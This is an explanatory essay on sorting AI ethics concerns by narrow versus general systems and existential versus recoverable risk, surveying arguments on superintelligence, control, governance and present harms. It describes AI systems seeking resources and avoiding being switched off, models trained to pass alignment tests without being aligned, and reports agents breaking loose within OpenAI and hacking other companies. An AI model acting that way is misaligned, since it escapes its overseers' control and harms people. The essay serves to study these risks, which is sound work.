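# Classifying AI ethics concerns by domain-specific versus general systems and by existential versus non-existential risk

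## The two distinctions and the four groups they produce

AI ethics is the study of the harms that artificial intelligence may do and of the duties of the people who build and use it. Its concerns range from a credit model that turns down black applicants to human extinction. Writers often classify these concerns by asking whether the system works in a single restricted area or across many unrelated tasks, and whether humanity could survive the harm and recover. The two questions are separate, so combining their answers gives four groups of concerns, though people usually associate bias and privacy with narrow systems and extinction with general ones.

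### Domain-specific and general systems

A domain-specific system, which many writers call "narrow AI", is competent only within one restricted area, such as scoring loans or predicting the shapes of proteins. Chess is the usual example. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) point out that a chess program works in a fixed problem space, with one board, a limited number of pieces and a small set of rules. It cannot do the dishes or diagnose a patient. A person who plays chess can also work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later write the scene into a novel.

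A general system is competent across many unrelated tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use animals to illustrate how this differs from a domain-specific system. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, and neither can learn to do what the other does, while a human who watches them can learn both. By this comparison, IBM's Deep Blue was like the bee, because it beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. An early definition quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also required "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers created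 it.

Generality comes in degrees. Even people are better at some cognitive tasks than others, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that it is debatable whether human intelligence is truly general. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes a framework that Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. In this framework, performance is depth, meaning how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. A system's breadth therefore depends on the target level. A chatbot may cover law, cookery and French at a beginner's level, but fewer subjects at a specialist's level.

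Morris and colleagues still gave breadth only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. Only an agent at the fifth level can do every cognitive task that people can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a percentage scale. It compares them with a well-educated adult, whose intelligence it divides into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as induction and spatial scanning. A percentage scale has no marked point at which a system becomes general, so "domain-specific" and "general" are best read as the two ends of a range, with a lot of software in between.

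### Existential, catastrophic and long-term risk

The second distinction goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A stolen car is a personal, endurable danger, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

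Even a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years would not count as existential, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom adds that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor.

In 2013 he reworded the definition, and *Extinction of the human species* gives the later version as premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes clear that a long and technologically advanced future could still be a disaster if it held little of value. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) names three forms this could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but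 stays "locked into a terrible form". An oppressive world government that nobody could ever remove would therefore qualify, even if everybody were still alive.

Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential must be lost, though very little can remain. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* suggests adding "the vast majority" to the definition. Philosophers have also argued about what "potential" means. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed a definition based instead on expected value, roughly how good the future is on average across the ways it might go. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the two approaches are equivalent in theory if "potential" is best understood, though she says she has no watertight argument for this. The choice of definition makes little difference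 in clear cases.

"Catastrophic" is a looser term than "existential". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, including existential risks. But when writers contrast "catastrophic" with "existential", they mostly mean very large harm that humanity could survive and recover from. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic, but a pandemic would be existential only if it caused human extinction or left survivors who could never rebuild. Laws that use the word "catastrophic" set their own thresholds.

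"Long-term" refers to time, and it causes more trouble than the other two terms because people so often use it as a polite substitute for "existential". An existential catastrophe could happen next year, while job losses that unfolded over fifty years would be a long-term problem but not an existential one. The date of a catastrophe can also be unclear. In discussing climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable, even if the end comes much later.

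Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but the people who set off the bomb had to go by what they knew. On this view, a risk is existential if, on present knowledge, there is some chance of the terminal outcome. So two people can share a definition and still classify the same AI system differently, because one thinks the worst outcome has a real chance of happening and the other thinks it has none.

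### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's order of topics

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", which circulated in 2011 and was published in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* in 2014, is an early and clear example of a text that organizes AI ethics by kind of system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with "machine learning and other domain-specific AI algorithms". They then turn to AGI and argue that a system acting in contexts nobody foresaw is a different class of safety problem. Next they discuss the moral status of machines and the odd properties that artificial minds might have, such as running much faster than a brain. They end with superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability.

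One example of a domain-specific system is a machine learning algorithm that a bank uses to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging that the algorithm discriminates by race. The bank replies that this is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges finds equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

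If the bank has used a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to see why, or even how, the program is judging people by race. With a more transparent method, such as a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the program relies on address information that picks out people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue more broadly that when a program takes over work with a social role, it should meet the demands that society makes of the people who did that work. People affected by its decisions should be able to predict them and find out who is responsible for a mistake. The program should also resist manipulation. For example, a scanner that looks for bombs in airline luggage is not much use if a passenger can defeat it by putting a certain shape next to a pistol.

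In the chapter's section on superintelligence, the stakes rise from "an individual scale" to "a global or cosmic scale", with the extinction of humanity as the example. This is an early form of the usual pairing of domain-specific systems with non-existential risk and general systems with existential risk, but the fit is looser than the chapter's order suggests. The individual-scale harms include both the unjust mortgage decision and the mistreatment of a machine that counts as a person, and such a machine could well be general. In the chapter's account, the stakes rise because of intelligence far above the human level, and generality alone would not be enough to raise them.

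### Crossing the two distinctions

Nobody seems to have invented the full four-way grid. It comes from combining two distinctions, whether a system is domain-specific or general and whether the risk it poses is existential or non-existential.

| | Humanity could recover | Existential |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain-specific system** | A loan model turns down qualified applicants because of their race | A biological design tool helps someone make a virus that ends civilisation |
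| **General system** | A chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice | A misaligned AGI takes control and humanity never regains it |

"Misaligned" here means the opposite of "aligned". Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or body, or of humanity as a whole.

The table sorts concerns, so a single system can appear in more than one box. The model behind the chatbot might also be an early version of what people fear in the box to its right. Most pandemics would belong in the left-hand column, and the virus example is existential only because it is assumed to be. In 2002 Bostrom listed an engineered "doomsday virus" among the ways intelligent life might end, separately from badly programmed superintelligence, but his virus needed only a malicious person and advances in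 genetics. In the table the software is an aid, and how much difference such a tool could make is disputed.

Most writing on AI ethics deals with the loan model or the misaligned AGI and neglects the other two groups. This is partly because different people were writing about each group.

### Two research communities

The AI ethics community is known for its work on fairness, privacy and other current harms. The AI safety community works on advanced AI that might be misaligned or otherwise dangerous. Both communities have loose boundaries, and some researchers belong to both. People began using these names for two sides of a dispute fairly recently. Earlier writers distinguished between near-term and long-term concerns.

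Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum traces the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon. When those predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow systems that worked, and "mainstream AI" came to mean building such systems and disavowing talk of the far future. That history largely explains why "present" and "narrow" became associated. The dispute intensified again after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Baum quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that the worry about superintelligence was "a distraction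 from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Baum's factions do not exactly match the ethics and safety communities. His presentists include computer scientists who prefer near-term work because they think it is better science and who consider its effects on society other people's responsibility. Some of his futurists mainly want to build a human-level machine for the intellectual achievement. He thought it more useful to divide people by whether they wanted AI for its own sake or for the good of society. That division would put Crawford and many of the people she criticised on the same side.

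A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described the same two camps and called the divide a mistake. In their account, short-term issues are immediate or imminent, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, while longer-term issues are less certain, such as the risk that AI develops "broad superhuman capabilities". They argue that policies and collaborations set up for short-term issues could significantly affect how the longer-term ones turn out, and that people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting.

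These labels sort concerns by time instead of scope. This did little harm while the systems in use were narrow and general ones were still to come, but language models changed that. Developers used to train a model for one job, such as translation, and it did badly at others. Burden et al. describe a newer approach in which a developer trains one model on a huge body of text and the user then tells it in words what to do. GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise a document and write a poem without retraining, and Burden et al. considered such models the first to approach a true general-purpose system. Today's leading models are general by any ordinary definition.

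Whether they are generally *intelligent* is disputed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that they are in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They grant that there is no sharp test, as Daily Nous reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but think that people can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the known mechanism by which a language model generates its output is enough to explain its behaviour without inferring understanding. In a comment under the Daily Nous report, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection, that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. Van Rooij and colleagues had already used a mathematical proof about the difficulty of learning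 human-like behaviour from examples to argue that AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys" of human cognition.

These objections are about what goes on inside the machine and how closely it resembles a mind. They don't change the fact that the same model can debug a program and explain a tenancy agreement, which is all the first distinction requires. So a harm that happens today may well come from a general system. If a bank asked a chatbot to screen its mortgage applications, it could face the same lawsuit that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined, with the same statistics as evidence, but the case would belong in the table's row for general systems.

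## The view that general systems pose a separate, existential problem

People who hold this view mostly accept that a general system can treat a mortgage applicant as unfairly as a narrow one can. They think it also raises a problem that narrow systems do not, because the usual ways of making a machine safe depend on knowing where it will work and what it might do there. Without those methods, a weak general system may give someone a wrong answer or a broken program, but they argue that one that outperforms people at almost everything could kill everyone.

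### Toasters, chess programs and general minds

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with the example of a toaster, whose designer imagines a slice of bread, works out what the heating element will do to it, and builds the machine accordingly. The purpose of making toast is represented only in the designer's mind, not in the toaster, so a cloth put in the slot may catch fire. Similarly, the designers of a nuclear reactor imagine events that could happen inside it, such as a valve failing or the core overheating, and engineer the reactor so that these do not end in disaster.

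Deep Blue already departed from this method, although it could only play chess. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many. Even if they had, the program would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. To build a machine that could beat Garry Kasparov, they had to give up predicting its moves. They could still be confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local" criterion because it concerns where the moves eventually lead.

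People pursue distant results across many domains. They do millions of things to feed themselves, and evolution prepared them specifically for only a few of these. They have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum. A general system would likewise meet situations that its designers never imagined, including some that no human has ever been in, so nobody could list the safe actions in advance. Engineers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, as something like "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". Unlike a toaster, a machine that meets this specification must be able to work out the consequences of what it does.

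The rules of chess define a win exactly and restrict a program to legal moves, so the worst Deep Blue could do was lose. The makers of a general system would have neither advantage, because harm to humans has no exact definition and no rulebook limits a system that can write software and send messages. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) similarly distinguishes between a system's scope, its behaviour and its results. A top chess program makes moves that nobody can predict, but it won't do anything except play chess. A general-purpose model can surprise its developers in all three respects. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text accurately, and it gained abilities they had neither predicted nor intended.

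Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the ethics of AGI would differ from that of ordinary machines in three ways:

- Programmers may be unable to predict what the system will do in a particular case, even if they have done everything right and the system is safe.
- Checking that the system is safe means checking what it is trying to do, because nobody can check how it behaves in every context.
- Engineers have to build ethical thinking into the machine, so ethics becomes part of their subject matter.

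They compare the makers of such a system to an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe but admits that it might flap its wings or inflate itself with helium. They grant that this sounds terrible but find it hard to see what other guarantee there could be. They hoped that an inspector could confirm from the design that the mind was searching for ethical solutions.

Modern models make that inspection difficult. Aguirre describes a neural network as mostly an enormous set of numbers that people cannot interpret. He argues that training can make a model say the right things without giving anyone reason to think it cares about them. But he concedes that training on human feedback works "surprisingly well", even though people can get around it with modest effort, and that current models have enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes. So describing good behaviour to a machine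 has been less of an obstacle in everyday use than a reader of the 2014 chapter might have expected, but checking what the machine is trying to do is still a problem.

### From a general system to human extinction

A general system with modest abilities might be hard to predict and still do little damage. To argue that generality leads to extinction, holders of this view need to explain why such a system would become more capable than people and why people would not survive if it did.

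In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. They argue that nothing stops AI progress at the human level, and that systems as general as people would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Their main evidence is the history of automation, including Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Aguirre explains how general systems could lead to superintelligence: once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, they can design better systems, which can then do the same.

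Go is a favourable example because it has an exact score and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Aguirre himself says that developers can probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any "discrete well-defined task". That description excludes governing a country but includes parts of AI research, since a developer can measure whether a new model predicts text better than the last one, and the feedback loop requires only that AI research speed up.

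In Aguirre's account, a superintelligent system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it will do better at a goal such as making money or reducing pollution if it gains resources and nobody switches it off. Similarly, companies that seek profit often end up seeking political influence too. He doubts that people could restrain such a system, and compares them to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern would not be in control even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted.

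*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) explains why loss of control could mean extinction. It calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a limited range of temperatures and pressures, while machines can operate in space or under the ocean. An unstoppable change to the planet could therefore cause extinction by pushing just one of these conditions out of range. Each particular way this could happen is unlikely, but there are many. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, which humans most likely could not survive on.

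However, this comparison depends on the assumption that developers pick their systems at random, which they do not. Critch and Krueger recognise this, saying that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety, but they leave open how much would be enough. They also accept only part of the usual pairing of general systems with existential risk, since they think a system could become prepotent without being general, for instance by copying itself faster than people could respond.

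### The argument from stakes

Some people find this whole chain of events improbable and still think it deserves priority, because so much would be lost. Bostrom put numbers on this in 2013. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. Now suppose that some action lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying the two gives the number of lives that the action saves in expectation:

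10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

By this calculation, a very small reduction in the risk is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives with certainty. Bostrom also gave a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, for a future in which civilisation spreads through space and runs minds on computers.

Critics object that the result depends on a guess. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-hundred-million probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If the true figure is a billion times smaller, the same action saves a tenth of a life in expectation. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a campaign warning of powerful AI might persuade a government to build it first. The same calculation would then give a hundred million expected lives lost. Because the probability is multiplied by 10¹⁶, a slight error in it outweighs any known benefit, such as the number of families a fairer lending rule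 would help.

Many people who worry about AI reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought it reasonable to tell governments that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers about what would follow if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. If that figure referred to extinction alone, the expected toll among the eight billion people now alive would be 400 million deaths, not counting future generations.

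These numbers are guesses too, and Hinton has also said that he actually puts the risk above 50%. Still, they address part of the objection, because at 5% or 10% the case no longer depends on a billion years of future people. But Bostrom's calculation uses a different quantity, which is how much a particular action would reduce the risk. A person could accept Hinton's 10% without knowing whether a given law or research grant would change it.

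The same calculation would favour work on engineered pandemics just as strongly, so the link to general systems has to come from the arguments about control. Critics also charge that this way of counting distracts from people whom AI is harming now.

Academics writing about AGI have largely adopted the same priorities. One researcher used discourse analysis to sort the positions in 81 articles and books on AGI ethics into themes. The works came from a May 2019 search of two databases, one mainly for engineering and computer science and one for philosophy, using terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Of these works, 38 appeared only in the technical database, 39 only in the philosophical one, and four in both. The technical writers wanted experts to have more say over AGI, while the philosophers put more trust in public deliberation, but both groups treated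 AGI ethics as fundamentally about reducing existential risk.

The search terms probably explain some of that agreement. People who write about superintelligence are likely to take the idea seriously, and the search would not find a sceptic who studies hiring software. The analysis is good evidence that the pairing of general systems with existential risk was standard among academics who wrote about AGI, but it does not show what AI researchers in general believed.

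### Aguirre's proposal to stop AGI and keep narrower tools

Aguirre, a physicist, has based a policy on this view. He does not want to ban general systems, and he recommends that people try today's chatbots. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. An autonomous system is one that acts with little human oversight. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "Tool AI" and would allow them, with more scrutiny for those that come close to having all three. For example, AlphaGo, which plays Go, is highly capable but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very knowledgeable system that only answers questions is general but passive. He thinks people can govern the risks from such tools as they govern those from other powerful technologies.

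His plan relies partly on liability law. A developer whose system combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm even if it had not been careless. The law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous products and, as Aguirre notes, to wild animals. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee control over it. Regulators would also license systems in tiers, and developers would have to provide safety guarantees before developing the most capable ones.

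To back up these rules, he proposes hard limits on computing power. No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The first limit was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote in March 2025. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the limits through them. For example, a chip can be made to connect only with chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator renews its licence. At least the United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

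Aguirre acknowledges that these limits are imperfect, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do and developers keep finding ways to use less of it. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, one that needed 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, and the limit would no longer stop it.

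The exemption for passive systems has a similar problem. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He also makes an exception to his scheme by putting an expert virology system in a higher regulatory tier even if it is narrow and passive.

Aguirre accepts that the plan would delay some cures for disease by holding off on AGI. He argues that humanity can always build AGI once it knows how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument offers little to people who are dying of those diseases now, so his case for making them wait depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is.

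### Evidence from current systems

In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that existing AI systems posed no existential risk when deployed, because their capabilities and range of uses were too limited. They did not expect this to hold forever. They thought that solutions to the safety problems of self-driving cars might carry over to more powerful AI, and that questions of fairness and accountability could become matters of survival once AI affected the whole world.

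*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book of the same name came out and reports that AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These were general systems doing damage that their developers had not intended, which is how people who hold this view expect an existential catastrophe to begin, though the break-ins themselves were far less serious than human extinction.

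In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that the incidents and faster AI progress have convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that development needs to slow down soon. She is much less confident about the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training has taught the model to pass such tests. These gaps matter because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue, safety depends on what a system is trying to do.

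The AI company Anthropic tries to make a detailed case for safety in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone having noticed. It expects its safeguards to limit much of the remaining danger, and rates the overall risk from misalignment as low. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

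In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

The ability to do AI research matters most here, because Aguirre expects it to take AI beyond the human level. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had extensive non-public data from Anthropic as well as the report itself. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

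## The view that present harms should come first

Many people who study AI's effects on society disagree with these priorities. Some accept that AI could one day cause human extinction but consider other problems more pressing. Others doubt that existential risk from AI is a useful category at all. Critics often run together four arguments:

- Present harms are documented, while existential ones are conjecture.
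- The people whom AI harms now are already disadvantaged.
- Talk of extinction helps AI companies by moving attention from their conduct to hypothetical machines.
- "AGI" is too poorly defined to anchor a class of risk.

Each of these could be right even if the others are wrong. For instance, a company might profit from a warning that is true.

### Documented harms and conjectured ones

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an editorial the next month, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already warned against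 science fiction presented as science. Price (2024) later criticised the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*.

In *AI Causes Real Harm*, an article for *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender (2023) listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They wanted policy to rest on research into harms like these. They complained that much of the writing about powerful AI came from corporate laboratories and that outsiders could not check it. For example, OpenAI reported that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but it would not let anyone see the data.

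*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) adds cases from law and medicine. A US federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and a preliminary study found that GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender. Both cases involve general systems, so this argument concerns how severe and certain a harm is, whatever kind of system causes it.

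Jecker and colleagues also cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said AI tools could entrench bias and 55% said they could make fraud easier. They take this as a sign that scientists worry mostly about immediate risks. But the poll was about the use of AI in science, and few people would bring up extinction in that context.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a more moderate case. It accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but recommends that policymakers with limited resources spend most of their time on more urgent problems. Its main reason is that progress seemed to be slowing. It claims that in July 2025 there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It also cites a survey in which 76%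 of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

El Louadi (2025) similarly argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good described machines designing ever better machines. For most of those years, however, no machine could do any AI research, so the lack of an explosion is weak evidence about what happens once machines can.

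METR's findings on automated research have made the claims about slow progress clearly less credible. A person can still hold that urgent problems should come first, but can no longer argue that extinction is not urgent on the grounds that AI systems cannot do AI research.

### A review of existential-risk papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made the most systematic attempt to show that the existential case is conjecture. In *AI going rogue?*, they looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" combined with artificial intelligence. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, read the remaining abstracts and, after further exclusions, kept 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using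 a coding sheet that covered its definition of AI, its treatment of time and probability, and its discussion of the economic and political conditions that AI depends on.

They report that many papers describe AI as a rival to humans and use its victories at games or benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. A considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states. One predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Estimates of probability are also common, and some are oddly exact. One estimate is that better language agents could reduce the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Almost none of the papers discuss chips, investment or who owns the infrastructure.

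Based on these findings, Bareis and colleagues suggest that readers and policymakers ask whether an argument switches from AI to AGI partway through, and whether its authors gain from drawing attention to AI. They conclude that the futures in these papers are mostly "wishful worries", a borrowed term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

The review shows that a lot of peer-reviewed writing on the subject is weak. It is harder to say how much, because the review describes most of its findings with phrases like "many papers" rather than counts. It acknowledges that two databases cannot cover every scientific view, and notes that critics seem to publish elsewhere. But many supporters of the existential view do too. Aguirre's proposal, which came out after the search, depends heavily on who makes the chips and how governments could control them. His argument does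 not require a conscious machine.

### Price's reply

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thinks the critics have overlooked a basic rule of risk management, which he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He and Matthew Connelly first made this case against *Nature*'s editors in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a few weeks after the editorial appeared.

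Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they turn out not to be having, because missing a real one can do so much harm. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that missing a real existential risk would be so harmful that the burden of proof should fall mainly on those who want to set the subject aside.

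His main illustration is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets warned that the weather would be too cold for them. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. The disaster was still hypothetical that evening, but calling it hypothetical would not have shown how likely it was.

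Price recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because the shuttle engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet built the AI system in question. He also considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He calls this reasonable but says it does not apply here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

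Bareis and colleagues would question that answer, since they think such figures make guesses look more precise than they are. If they are right, Price relies on the figures too heavily. But their doubt applies equally to an estimate close to zero, and anyone who wants to drop the subject needs a reason to think the probability is that low.

Price's rule is less useful for setting priorities. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. That would justify an investigation, but it would not put extinction ahead of malaria, which kills several hundred thousand people every year. The case for putting extinction first requires a much higher probability, such as Hinton's 10%, and a way to reduce it. Price wants a community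 that works on both kinds of risk.

Jecker and colleagues compare AI with other dangers that could become existential, including nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They assume that these dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential, and find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about them. But a government could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons, so the comparison is not a reason to do less about AI.

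### People who are already disadvantaged

The second argument is about who is harmed. Hanna and Bender point out that when institutions hand decisions to automated systems, poor people lose power and police watch Black and Indigenous families more closely. Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute where Hanna works, and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the point in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and that its environmental damage and unsafe products disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

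Jecker and colleagues make the fullest ethical case for putting present harms first. They criticize longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They report that William MacAskill, one of its leading defenders, concedes that it directs resources away from problems such as global poverty. They also object that longtermists claim to speak for all of humanity but come mostly from a narrow, Western group. In many African traditions, for example, people may owe more to members of their own community than to strangers in the distant future. Datasets can also leave people out. A household in the United States can produce a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, produces none.

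These are good reasons to distrust a ranking of harms that depends on enormous numbers of future people. They are weaker against Price, who can base his case on the eight billion people alive today, many of whom are poor. Jecker and colleagues say that people who never exist because of AI are not wronged, but the people it killed would be. The origins of the concern about extinction don't settle the matter either. If everyone who held it were a rich Western man influenced by dubious ideas, that might explain why they overlooked wage theft, but a powerful system would be just as hard to control.

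Still, some duties do not depend on which harm is larger. A bank that unfairly rejects black applicants should stop and compensate them, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence. Priorities matter when present harms and extinction risk compete for something scarce, such as a legislature's time. Even then, Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens", which means taking extinction risk seriously alongside present harms and giving special attention to disadvantaged groups.

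### What companies gain from talk of extinction

*Nature*'s editors suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about their paper, Gebru and Torres make the related charge that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". A company that talks about protecting humanity's future can present itself as a safety organisation while selling unsafe products. Bender still held a version of this view in January 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* quoted her as saying that by "AI" companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

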